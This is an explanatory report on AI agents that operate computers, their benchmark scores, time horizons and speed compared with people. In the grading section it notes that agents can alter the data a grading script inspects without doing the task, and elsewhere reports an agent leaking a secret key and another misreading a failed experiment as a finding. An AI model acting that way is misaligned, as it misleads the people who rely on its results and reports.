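# How much AI agents that operate computers directly could speed up programming and AI research

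## What it means for an AI to operate a computer, and what counts as a speedup

A computer-use agent is an AI system that completes tasks by operating a computer itself, through the screen, a terminal (a text window for running commands and scripts), or both. A person describes the result they want in ordinary language, and the agent opens programs, clicks, types, runs commands and reads the results. A plain chatbot can explain how to repair a broken web page, but a person still has to make the repair.

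Programmers and AI researchers do most of their work on computers, so agents that operate computers directly could speed up software development, and with it the development of AI. The size of the speedup depends on whether it is measured for a single task, for everything a person produces or for the progress of a whole field. An agent can finish a task ten times faster while the field progresses at almost the same rate as before.

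*A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (Sager, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition. It reviews 87 agents from the literature of 2018 to 2024, including systems that write code to control an interface but excluding coding agents. That definition would leave out most of the cases relevant to programming.

### The agent loop

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to add a "Create badge" button to a visitor sign-in page and make sure it works. After writing the code, the agent has to look at the page to check the button. This check is close to a worked example in OpenAI's developer guide for computer use.

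An AI model operates a computer through an ordinary program, called a driver or harness, that carries out the model's requests. The model first sends a request to read the page. The driver returns the visible text and lists a text box labelled "Name" and a button labelled "Create badge". The model then instructs the driver to type "Mira" into the box and click the button. The page's own code runs and adds the line "Badge ready: Mira". The model reads the page again, finds the line and reports that the button works. If nothing had appeared, the agent would have changed the code and repeated the clicks. In OpenAI's example, the surrounding script also checks the result independently of the model by comparing the text on the page with the expected text and raising an error if they differ.

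Sager and colleagues put the loop in the notation of agent theory. At time *t* the computer is in some state *s<sub>t</sub>*, of which the agent sees only a part, the observation *o<sub>t</sub>*. Given that observation and the instruction *i*, the agent picks an action *a<sub>t</sub>* according to its policy π:

*a<sub>t</sub>* ~ π( · | *o<sub>t</sub>*, *i* )

In practice, the agent also needs some memory of earlier observations. Many errors arise because the agent's observation, *o<sub>t</sub>*, differs from the computer's actual state, *s<sub>t</sub>*. For example, the page can display "Badge ready" when the database has saved nothing, and an agent that reads only the page will wrongly conclude that the job is finished.

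The observation in this example was text. Many agents look at a screenshot instead, and then something has to convert "click the button" into screen coordinates, which researchers call grounding. In *Browser use tool*, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, advises developers to have the agent read a page's structure first where it has a usable one. A line of text that names a button and gives it a reference number often takes less processing than a picture, and the reference still works if the layout shifts. Embedded video and remote desktops often have no such structure, so the agent has to use a screenshot. Sager and colleagues argue that the structure is so often missing or inconsistent in real software that agents should rely on sight, as people do, though the experiments behind that advice are from 2024 or earlier. Even when the structure is available, a programmer who wants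 to know whether a banner covers the new button needs the picture.

A step is one turn of the loop, in which the agent observes the computer's state and issues an action or a batch of actions. Every step requires a round trip to the model, so the number of steps affects speed. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* describes how the model can save steps by sending a short sequence of actions, such as click, type and take a screenshot, in a single reply. The driver runs the actions in order. If the click fails, the driver skips the rest, because the typing would land in the wrong place, and the model plans again based on what happened. Long jobs still take many steps. Leading agents average more than 300 per task on XLANG Lab and collaborators' *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a benchmark built from long office and professional workflows.

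Anthropic also warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking. It suggests a standing instruction to take a screenshot after each step and evaluate the result before moving on. This improves reliability but adds back the round trips that batching was supposed to save.

### Three channels

An agent can use software in three ways. It can work through the graphical interface, using the windows, buttons and menus made for people. It can issue text commands and run scripts in a terminal. It can also use a programmatic interface, or API, which lets one program call another without going through a screen.

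The agent can check the badge button from the earlier example in three ways. Through the graphical interface, it can click the button and look at the result. In the terminal, it can run a test script that loads the page in an invisible browser and prints "pass" or "fail". Through the programmatic interface, it can send the server the same request the button would send and read the reply. This last check is quick, but it would pass even if the button were off the edge of the screen.

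jxnl.co's *three ways codex can use a computer* (2026), a practitioner's guide to OpenAI's coding agent Codex, has a rule of thumb for choosing: use the narrowest tool that can finish the job. Screen control works with almost any app and is usually the slowest option, since the agent has to look, click, wait and look again. OpenAI's *Computer Use* gives Codex users much the same advice and lists jobs for which a coding agent does need the screen. They include testing a desktop app that Codex is building, reproducing a bug that appears only in the graphical interface, and reading a data source that has no plugin. When GitHub (2026) added screen control to its coding assistant Copilot, it likewise pointed to older software with no API or command line.

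Current agents mix these channels within one job. Anthropic's sample set-up gives Claude the screen, a terminal and a text editor together. OpenAI recommends letting its model GPT-6 Astra write short programs that move the mouse and press the keys. One reply can then include a loop or a condition, such as "open each row until one shows an error". It is hard to say whether such an agent is using the screen or running code, so it is also hard to measure how much screen control contributes to what the agent achieves.

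Research on agents that follow instructions on a computer goes back at least to 2009, but the commercial history starts on 22 October 2024, when Anthropic released computer use as a public beta, announced in *Introducing computer use* (2024). The company called it "at times cumbersome and error-prone". Claude saw the screen as a series of screenshots and could miss anything that appeared only briefly between them. During one demonstration, it accidentally stopped the screen recording and lost the footage, according to Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*. OpenAI followed on 23 January 2025 with Operator, an agent that worked in its own web browser and asked the user to take over for passwords and payments (*Introducing Operator*, 2025). By July the company had made it part of ChatGPT. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026) announced that several agents could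 work in the background on one Mac while its owner used other apps. On 23 July OpenAI shut down its separate computer-use model, and its general models now do that work, according to Browserless' *OpenAI Computer Use Integration*. Copilot gained screen control on 1 October, and Google's Gemini app for the Mac followed in November, according to Deutscher's *Google adds computer use capabilities to Gemini’s Mac app* (2026).

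### What the person still does

Z Potentials' *深度｜a16z对谈OpenAI产品负责人* (2026), a Chinese transcript of a podcast by the venture capital firm a16z, gives a good example of manual work that agents can take over. James Sun, who works on computer use at OpenAI, gets reports of product problems over the chat program Slack, usually with a log attached from the error-tracking service Sentry. Sun used to decide which reports mattered, go to Sentry, download the log and give it to Codex to assess. Now one of OpenAI's "dots", personal agents that each have a computer in the cloud, follows the reports, logs in to Sentry, extracts the log and sends him an analysis. Sun no longer has to type, click and copy between windows for this task. Users can also spend much less time monitoring the work, since Codex can schedule tasks for itself and resume them days later.

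Sun still sets the goal, though loosely, and the dot judges which feedback is important. Codex asks permission before it uses an app, unless the user has chosen to always allow that app, and it can't log in as an administrator or approve the Mac's own security prompts. Somebody still has to check the result. OpenAI tells developers to verify the actual outcome instead of relying on the model's final answer, and to keep users in control of purchases, destructive changes and other steps that are hard to reverse.

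This remaining work takes time, and a faster agent doesn't reduce it. According to Sun, a person can watch every click while an agent is slow but gains little by it, and nobody can follow once the agent is fast. OpenAI's partial answer is a second model, called Guardian, that checks whether each action is safe and fits the user's written intent. Companies can decide which kinds of action go through. If an action does need a person's approval and the agent waits an hour for it, that hour is lost however quickly the agent clicks.

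### Three meanings of "faster"

*Task speedup* is how many times faster a given task goes with AI than without it. If a task takes an hour without AI and six minutes with it, its task speedup is ten.

*Researcher uplift* is the factor by which AI raises a researcher's useful output, as if the person did everything that many times faster. Only useful output counts, so if a paper needs one chart, an agent that draws ten in the time one used to take has not raised the researcher's output tenfold.

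*Research speedup* is the factor by which AI raises the overall pace of AI progress, after compute (computing power) and other inputs are counted.

A hypothetical project shows how much the three can differ. A researcher wants to test a new way of training a model. An agent takes over the operating work, launching training runs and collecting results into tables and charts, and does it ten times faster.

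| Part of the project | Hours without the agent | Hours with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Launching runs, collecting results, making charts | 10 | 1 |
| Designing experiments, interpreting results, writing | 70 | 70 |
| Waiting for training runs to finish | 120 | 120 |
| Whole project | 200 | 191 |

The task speedup is 10. The researcher's own work falls from 80 hours to 71, an uplift of about 1.13. The whole project runs about 1.05 times as fast, and if every project in the field were like this one and nothing else changed, the research speedup would also be about 1.05. A faster agent would hardly help, because the project would still take 190 hours even if the operating work took no time.

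The example understates what the agent could contribute a little, for two reasons. First, researchers work on other projects during the 120 hours their runs take. An uplift of 1.13 could therefore mean up to 13% more projects, provided the laboratory has enough experiment compute (the computing power used to test research ideas) to run them. If its machines are already full, the extra projects have to wait. Second, the table assumes that the agent doesn't shorten the waiting time, which may be wrong. When a training run crashes at midnight and nobody notices until eight, the project loses eight hours. An agent that monitors the run and restarts it saves those hours with a few minutes of operating work. The share of the day that people spend at the keyboard is therefore a poor guide to how much they would gain from having an agent do that work.

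### Working faster and working in parallel

Agents can produce more per day if each one works faster or if more of them work at once. Ari Weinstein, Sun's colleague at OpenAI, says in the same interview that an agent's speed sometimes doesn't matter, because it works in the background while the person does something else. Speed matters much more when the next job can't start until the current one ends. Weinstein also says that OpenAI's agents already use a computer faster than an ordinary person and are close to overtaking experts, though this is a company's claim about its own product.

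An agent that needs 40 minutes for a chore a programmer could do in 20 has a task speedup of one half. But if the programmer spends only two minutes writing the instruction and checking the result, delegating the chore still frees 18 minutes. Ten copies of the agent working on ten unrelated chores finish in 40 minutes, while the programmer would need 200. If each chore needs the result of the one before, the extra copies don't help, and the ten chores take 400 minutes, twice as long as the programmer would need.

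Programming and research include many tasks that can be split among agents and many that can't. Ten agents can each try the badge page in a different browser. Hunting for a bug often can't be divided this way, because each test depends on what the last one revealed, so only a faster agent helps. In principle, ten agents can try ten settings of the same training method at once, but ten full-size runs need ten times the compute of one. Agents sharing a machine can also interfere with each other. According to jxnl.co, Codex works in the background on a Mac but takes over the active desktop on Windows. And if one person has to approve everything, that person still has to check the ten agents' results one after another.

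## What benchmarks show about computer use

An agent saves time only on work it can finish. Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed scoring method, to measure how often agents finish tasks on a computer. The best agents now score above the human baseline on short desktop tasks, but on workflows that take a person an hour or two, they usually do part of the work and then get something wrong.

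### Short desktop tasks

The best-known benchmark is OSWorld, which academic researchers released in 2024. It has 369 tasks in everyday programs such as the Chrome browser, the LibreOffice office suite and the code editor VS Code. Each attempt starts on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that researchers can reset to the same state every time. The agent receives an instruction and works until it declares the task finished or runs out of steps. A script then inspects the machine. If the task was to save a spreadsheet as a PDF, for example, the script looks for the file and checks its contents. The agent can use any method, but an almost correct result counts as a failure.

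A typical OSWorld task takes a person about two minutes. Human testers completed 72.4% of the tasks, and the best model initially completed 12.2% in 2024. Anthropic reported 14.9% when it released computer use that October, and three months later OpenAI reported 38.1% for the model behind Operator. By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the benchmark, according to *OSWORLD 2.0*.

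This result doesn't show that Claude is better at using a computer than a skilled person. The human testers failed more than a quarter of these two-minute tasks, so they were hardly experts in the software. Few of the tasks involve more than one or two applications. An audit by the research group Epoch AI also found that agents can do many of the tasks largely through the terminal, so a high score doesn't prove skill with a graphical interface.

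### Measuring tasks by human time

A percentage on one benchmark is hard to compare with a percentage on another. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, gets around this by converting scores into a time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR first estimates how long a human expert needs for each task. It then fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the length of the task. In its simplest form, the curve is

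*p* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−β log₂(*h*/*t*)</sup>)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. On METR's software tasks β averages about 0.6, which means that each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. A model with a two-minute horizon would then succeed on about 14% of 16-minute tasks.

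In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied this method to nine existing benchmarks. The best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on software, mathematics contests and science questions. The horizon for computer use, as of March 2025, was about 50 times shorter. The horizon on METR's own software tasks was about 100 minutes, so the horizon for computer use was around two minutes.

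The estimate is rough. METR had only each model's overall OSWorld score, not its results on individual tasks, so it had to assume β was 0.6 there too. It took human times from the lengths of recorded demonstrations and raised them to allow for tasks that people failed. Elsewhere in the analysis, METR puts the gap at 40 to 100 times.

METR tentatively attributed agents' low scores to poor tooling. OSWorld had found that 75% of the failures it examined came from inaccurate mouse clicks. A model could work out that it should press "Save" and still miss the button. METR noted that this might not explain the low scores on WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks where agents read the structure of the page instead of a picture.

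Models have since become much better at clicking. ScreenSpot-Pro tests whether a model can locate a described item in a screenshot of professional software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 92.7% for that model, up from 76.9% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Time horizons for computer use also seem to have grown. Putting Opus 4.8's 83.5% into METR's formula gives a horizon of about 18 minutes, using a typical human time of just under three minutes after METR's correction for human failures. But METR warns that such estimates can be far off when the horizon is much longer than the benchmark's typical task, as it is here, so longer tasks are a better test.

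### Longer workflows: OSWorld 2.0

OSWorld 2.0 has 108 workflows with a median human time of 1.6 hours, about 48 times the median in the original.

In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim. It reads the company's reimbursement guide, then fills in an old web portal. The receipts are in an email inbox, the matching charges are on a bank's website, and the employee's details appear only in a previous expense report. While the agent is working, a new email arrives that changes what it should claim. Some of the evidence conflicts, so the agent should ask the user before submitting.

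To make such tasks repeatable, the benchmark uses self-hosted copies of 31 web services, including email, banking and team chat. It can insert a message at a chosen point in a run. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, simulates the user. It answers the agent's questions using only a limited set of facts about the task, which the agent can get only by asking.

These features make the benchmark more like real work, but they affect a minority of the tasks. Only ten of the 108 tasks change while the agent is working, and six test whether it asks the user at the right moment. Realism is also limited because a small group of trained annotators, who learned the software from tutorials and documentation, wrote about 90% of the tasks. Interviews with practitioners yielded good tasks but cost too much to use widely. Most of the tasks aren't programming, since software and databases accounted for 17.8%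 when the researchers matched tasks to occupations.

A script checks the final state of the computer against an average of 27 checkpoints per task. For the expense claim, these could include the correct amount, account code and attachments. This yields two easily confused scores. The full-completion score is the share of tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint, while the partial score is the average share of checkpoints it passes per task.

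An agent's partial score can be much higher than the share of tasks it completes in full. Suppose each task has 27 independent checks and the agent has a 95% chance of passing each one. Its partial score will average 95%, but it will fully complete only about 25% of the tasks, because 0.95<sup>27</sup> ≈ 0.25. To fully complete half of them, it would need to pass each check about 97.5% of the time.

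Real failures aren't independent in this way. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result, with 20.6% full completion and a partial score of 54.8%. This means it earned about 43% of the credit, on average, on the tasks it didn't finish. It often left much of the work on these tasks undone, rather than making one small slip.

| Agent | Task set | Full-completion score | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
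| Claude Opus 4.8 | All 108 tasks, June 2026 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | All 108 tasks, June 2026 | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | All 108 tasks, June 2026 | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Offline subset, August 2026 version | not listed | 65.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Offline subset, August 2026 version | not listed | 70.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Offline subset, August 2026 version | not listed | 72.6% |

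The share of workflows that models fully completed fell steeply as the workflows got longer. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 finished 20–24% of the workflows that take a person less than 45 minutes. None of the models the researchers plotted finished more than 10% of those that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none finished any that take longer.

If we treat every task as having the median length, METR's formula gives Opus 4.8 a horizon of roughly 20 minutes on this benchmark. This is close to the 18 minutes from the much shorter OSWorld-Verified tasks. If both are about right, the horizon for computer use grew tenfold between March 2025 and June 2026, doubling every four to five months. These figures are consistent with METR's 2025 finding that computer use was improving about as fast as software and reasoning but was about two years behind.

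Still, they support only a loose comparison. *OSWORLD 2.0* reports that agents often fail tasks that people find easy, so human time predicts success less well here than the formula assumes. Growth from two minutes to 20 may also have been unusually easy. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 software tasks and 26 AI systems, and estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for AI depends on the time it takes humans. Difficulty hardly rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If desktop tasks follow the same pattern, the next tenfold increase will be harder.

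### Why agents fail long workflows

Agents tested on OSWorld 2.0 generally carried out individual actions well but lost track of the task as a whole, so poor clicking no longer explains most failures. The agents forgot conditions in the instructions, missed messages that arrived while they were working, guessed when they should have asked the user, and submitted work without checking it. They did worst when they had to recover information that the instructions left out, keep track of many items, or decide which of two conflicting records was current.

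In the expense claim, an agent can fill in every field of the portal correctly and still fail because it never went back to the inbox. The same weakness would matter in programming, where developers seldom list every convention of the codebase when they ask for a new feature, and a colleague may change the specification partway through.

The agents also put little effort into fixing their own mistakes. Recovery and repair together made up less than 7% of activity in every model the researchers examined, while waiting alone made up nearly 14% of actions. Using more tokens (the units of text that a model processes and produces) didn't help much. Opus 4.8 used about 224,000 output tokens per task and GPT-5.5 about 37,000, but Opus 4.8 scored only about five points higher on partial score and eight points higher on full completion. Opus 4.8 cost an average of $72 per task and GPT-5.5 cost $26,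 which works out to about $350 and $200 per fully completed workflow.

Agents did much of the work behind these scores without using the screen, so the scores don't measure screen use alone. Terminal commands made up 25% of all actions, and mouse clicks made up 27%. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, programmatic interfaces and files. This worked well when the data had a clear structure, and less well when a condition appeared only on the screen. Opus 4.7 split its effort evenly between these methods and the screen, at about 37% each, and was better at preserving details that existed only in the interface. MiniMax M3, a weaker model, switched between approaches the most and scored zero on 45% of its runs. The researchers suspect that switching itself hurts performance, but they had only one run per model, and a weak model may switch because its first approach has already failed.

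### Later scores

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra lists a partial score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. The comparable figure from June is 54.8%, not 20.6%. Even this comparison is imperfect, because OpenAI used an August version of the benchmark and only the tasks that work without internet access. The fairest comparison is with other models on the same subset, where Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7%. The results show real progress, but Astra's lead over rivals is small.

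It is hard to infer from this how many workflows Astra finishes in full. If it earned 43% of the credit on the workflows it didn't finish, as Opus 4.8 did in June, it finished about 52% of all workflows. If it earned 60%, which is plausible for a stronger model, it finished only about 32%. Epoch AI's chart of the benchmark uses full completion, and the accompanying data includes the partial scores. Full completion is more useful for someone who wants to hand over a whole job.

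The same announcement includes results for two related benchmarks. Agents' Last Exam covers professional work more broadly, and graphical software is the main tool in only 34% of its public tasks. Astra scored 59.3% on it and GPT-5.6 Sol 53.6%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work in a terminal, Astra scored 57.9% and Sol 37.3%. The best agents therefore fail hard terminal tasks fairly often too, so using graphical interfaces can't be their only difficulty.

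### Software tasks with checkable answers

The numbers for software are much higher. METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

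Twenty-seven hours is about 80 times the roughly 20 minutes that the June results imply for computer use. The longer figure comes from newer models, so the gap would be smaller, though still large, between models of the same date. An agent that writes and runs code gets exact text back and can test its work repeatedly. Developers can also train a model on thousands of such problems because a computer can mark the answers. Exact feedback, repeated testing and automatic marking are much less available in long office workflows.

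An agent with a 27-hour horizon fails half of the tasks that take a person 27 hours. The agent itself may need far less or far more time.

The rate of growth is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, recalculated METR's figures to allow for uncertainty about how long people really take. METR's original method treats the average time of the people who succeeded as exact, even when only a few tried, and ignores those who failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if METR's human times were consistently too long or too short, by about as much as one person differs from another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. A horizon of 27 hours could then be as short as about 12 hours or as long as about 62.

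Research includes a lot of work that no script can score, and METR added some tasks of this kind to its update. When models had to design new evaluations of AI, METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, but the evidence so far suggests they are much better at carrying out well-specified research than at deciding what research is worth doing.

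### Real work at a research organisation

Epoch AI gave six models tasks that its employees do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it uses for employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The models had to find context and use tools, as the staff do. In October 2026 the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. If an employee had submitted the work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision on every task.

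One of the failures is especially relevant to AI research. Astra had to run a small pilot experiment on other models, and it set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't produce an answer. Astra took these failures to be an important finding about what the models could do. Most automatic checks would have found nothing wrong, since the experiment ran and the results went into a report. A researcher who trusted the report would have lost time, even if the agent had produced it quickly.

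In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models. Again, none of the six met the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch's overall index of AI capabilities.

This is the most realistic of these tests, but it comes from a single organisation whose work involves a lot of writing, judgement and visual taste. Models did better on its clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. Epoch removes tasks from the test once models can do them. It dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Hong and colleagues say that Epoch now partly automates this step in its daily work. Models can therefore keep failing every task in the test while they take over more and more of the actual work.

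### What scores imply for speed

A score is the share of tasks that an agent gets right, and it doesn't measure time. METR notes that speed or productivity may matter more economically than the time horizon. Agents with similar scores can work at very different speeds. Opus 4.8 finished 18.5% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks in an average of 190 steps when it took one action per step, and 20.6% in an average of 103 steps when it took several. In OpenAI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for its predecessor.

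A full-completion score limits how much time a person can save. Suppose a task would take someone *T* minutes. Giving it to an agent and checking the result takes *c* minutes, and the agent succeeds with probability *p*. If it fails, the person discards its work and does the whole task themselves. Not counting time spent waiting for the agent, the person spends *c* + (1 − *p*)*T* minutes on average.

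Take a 96-minute task, the median in OSWorld 2.0, and ten minutes for instructions and checking.

| Chance that the agent succeeds | Person's average time | How many times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 20.6% | 86 minutes | 1.1 |
| 50% | 58 minutes | 1.7 |
| 90% | 20 minutes | 4.9 |
| 100% | 10 minutes | 9.6 |

At the June success rate, the agent hardly helps. If checking takes 30 minutes instead of 10, using the agent slows the person down. Most of the time savings come as reliability nears 100%, and the last ten points save more time than the first fifty. This is one reason benchmark scores can rise for a long time with little effect on how fast people work, and why the effect could then grow quickly.

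Real work departs from these simple assumptions in both directions. A person can often use a half-finished result, so a partial score has some value. Automatic tests also reduce *c* to almost nothing for some programming jobs. But the formula assumes that checking catches every failure. A ten-minute check could easily miss a mistake like Astra's faulty experiment, and finding it later may take longer than doing the work by hand.

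### When the grader is wrong

All of this assumes that the scores are accurate, but sometimes they aren't. The OSWorld team released OSWorld-Verified partly because some of the original tasks and checking scripts were faulty. For the new benchmark, they looked for errors that would make scores too high or too low.

A grading script can accept bad work. *OSWORLD 2.0* describes a task that asks for the shortest walking route. If the script checks only the places along the way, an agent can get credit for a driving route. Agents can also use files, browser storage or programmatic interfaces to change the data the script inspects without doing the task the user described.

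A grader can also reject correct work, for example because a document's formatting is slightly different. Such errors lower full-completion scores far more than partial ones. If each check wrongly fails a correct result just 1% of the time, a perfect agent will still fail about 24% of tasks with 27 checks, while its partial score drops by only one percentage point. Low full-completion scores on long workflows could therefore understate what agents can do, even when the grading is quite careful.

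To check the tasks and their scoring, the researchers had coding agents write tests of the scoring rules, had two people work through each task independently, and studied trial runs by leading agents for unexpected solutions. They revised or dropped tasks when the results disagreed. For judgements that a script can't make, such as whether an email suits its context, they used a language model with a checklist of yes-or-no questions. These judgements account for 11.5% of the total score, and never more than half of the score on any one task.

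Companies don't all use the same grader, either. Anthropic modified both the tasks and the grading of OSWorld 2.0 for the Claude Fable 5.1 system card, a document about the model's abilities and risks. OpenAI left those results out of its comparison and used scores from the official settings instead. The two companies' own figures therefore come from different tests.

Even a correct grade covers only what a benchmark's designers thought to check. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, an agent had to upload a software project to the code-hosting service GitLab. It succeeded, but it also uploaded a file containing a secret access key. The researchers caught this because they had written separate checks for harmful side effects, which they ran on only some of the tasks.

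## How long agents take compared with people

An agent can complete a task correctly and still take longer than a person would have. Its elapsed time, *T*, has three parts:

*T* = *n* × *s* + *W*<sub>software</sub> + *W*<sub>person</sub>

Here *n* is the number of steps and *s* is the average time per step. The two *W* terms are the time the agent spends waiting for software and for a person's answer or approval.

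Suppose an agent changes a setting in a program and rebuilds it to see whether a bug is gone. If the agent needs 30 steps of ten seconds each, the steps take five minutes. If the build takes another ten minutes and the programmer takes 15 to approve the change, the job takes half an hour. An agent that completed its steps twice as fast would save only two and a half minutes.

The timing studies so far mostly measure *n* × *s*. Their tasks involve few slow builds, and nobody has to approve anything.

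### Where the time went in 2025

*OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) is the first detailed study of how long computer-use agents take and why. In one example, an agent took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs of a document. By the paper's estimate, a typical user would need less than 30 seconds.

To find out where the time went, the researchers ran an open-source agent, Agent S2, on 37 OSWorld tasks and timed each part of its work. At each step, Agent S2 uses a large model, here GPT-4.1, to plan the next action. A smaller model finds the right place on the screen, and the agent clicks or types. The agent then takes a new screenshot and uses the large model to check whether the action worked. Planning and checking took 75% to 94% of the time, depending on the application, while taking screenshots and carrying out actions together took only 2% to 5%.

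Steps also got slower as a task went on, and late steps could take three times as long as early ones. The agent sends the model its whole history with each step, so by step ten the request includes the screenshots, plans and comments from steps one to nine. The model has to process all of this before it can reply. In one run, Agent S2 took more than 40 minutes to set up a restricted user account and used all 50 of its permitted steps.

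Because later steps take longer, wasted steps add a disproportionate amount of time. If the time per step rises evenly from one unit at the first step to three at the fiftieth, 50 steps take 100 units and 25 steps take about 37. Halving the number of steps therefore cuts the time by almost two thirds.

To count the wasted steps, two graduate students found the shortest sequence of actions they could for each of OSWorld's 369 tasks. They checked each other's sequences and carried them out to confirm that they passed. In a second set, they grouped actions that require only one look at the screen into single steps, such as clicking a spreadsheet cell, typing a formula and filling the column. Grouping cut the average spreadsheet task from 13.6 steps to 5.9. It helps less in programs where actions keep opening new windows, such as the email program Thunderbird, where the average fell only from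 9.6 steps to 8.8.

The researchers then compared these sequences with the published records of 16 agents. In the final version of their paper, from 2026, the leading agents took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. The first version gave a range of 1.4 to 2.7 because the scoring was different.

Both versions divide an agent's success rate by an efficiency score. In the first version, a solved task scores the number of necessary steps divided by the number the agent took, so solving a six-step task in 12 steps scores half a point. A failed task scores zero. Agent S2, running on Google's Gemini 2.5, solved 41.4% of the tasks. Its efficiency score was 28.2% against the single-action sequences and 17.4% against the grouped ones, which gives ratios of about 1.5 and 2.4. The later efficiency scores, 15.6% and 9.6%, also penalize steps spent on failed tasks, so the ratios rise to 2.7 and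 4.3. The later figures better reflect how much effort an agent wastes overall, since failed attempts take time too. But they aren't plain step counts, and they exaggerate how many extra steps the agent takes when it succeeds.

The agent would have been slow even if it had taken the fewest possible steps. The 40-minute run averaged about 48 seconds per step, though the early steps perhaps took 24 seconds each if the time per step rose evenly. The shortest sequences for tasks in the word processor LibreOffice Writer average nine actions. At 24 seconds per action, they would take nearly four minutes, while a person takes about two minutes to complete a typical OSWorld task.

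Giving the agent a text description of the interface didn't reliably help. Abhyankar and colleagues added an accessibility tree, a structured list of the items in a window, to the screenshot. Producing the list took 3 to 26 seconds, and it could add thousands of tokens to every request. With the list, the number of steps rose from 21 to at least 50, the limit for a run, on one Writer task, but fell from 49 to 17 on a task in the image editor GIMP. They tested only one task per application, so we can't tell from these results which applications benefit.

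### Short tasks in 2026

In *ComponentBench*, Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026) timed newer models on much smaller tasks, each built around one part of a web page, such as a date picker or a slider. In one task, a page shows three similar tables, and the agent has to filter the invoices table to show late payments in euros, then click that table's "Apply" button. One person did all 2,910 tasks twice, and the researchers kept the shorter recording of each task. These recordings average 4.8 seconds.

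On the tasks they solved, the agents took 3.7 to 21.5 times as long as the person, depending on the model and on how it saw and controlled the page. Extra steps explain little of this gap. When the agents had a screenshot plus either an accessibility tree or numbered labels on the clickable items, their median step count matched the person's, but they still took roughly four to nine times as long. The person needed less than two seconds per step, which is hard to match for an agent that waits for a large model's reply at every step.

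The table gives average seconds per solved task for four of the models.

| Model | Screenshot and accessibility tree | Screenshot only | Browser tool, up to four actions per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 14.7 | 14.2 | 17.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21.5 | 27.6 | 32.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.9 | 23.0 | 36.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 32.1 | 71.8 | 36.3 |

The fastest way to present a page depended on the model. GPT-5.4 was faster with the screenshot alone, but GPT-5 mini took more than twice as long that way, partly because it needed on average 3.6 times as many steps as the person.

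The browser tool, in the last column, had the longest average time for five of the six models that Guan and colleagues tested in this way, even though taking several actions per turn should save round trips. The comparison doesn't isolate that effect, because the tool also gives the model more information to process, and agents using it solved more tasks, so its average probably includes some harder ones.

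A stronger model wasn't necessarily faster. Claude Opus 4.6, using screenshots alone, solved 65.4% of a separate set of 912 hard tasks. It averaged 67 seconds on the tasks it solved, 9.5 times as long as the person. Opus 4.6 is several releases old, and the researchers didn't use Anthropic's full computer-use software, which might have improved its results. The comparison also favors the person, who had a second attempt at every task. However, two other people who repeated some of the tasks took about as long as the first person.

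*OSExpert* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a wider gap. Its 113 tasks involve longer procedures, unfamiliar interfaces and precise mouse work, such as tracing the outline of an object in GIMP. Experts who had practised the tasks took 11 to 48 seconds on average, depending on the category. Existing agents took 83 to 1,260 seconds. The researchers summarise this as about 5 to 50 times as long, though individual averages range from about 3 to about 70 times the experts' time.

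These times include failed attempts. No existing agent solved more than about 10% of the tasks in any category, so the times mostly measure how long an agent spends on tasks it fails. The researchers stopped each attempt after 30 steps, and a higher limit would probably have made the agents look even slower.

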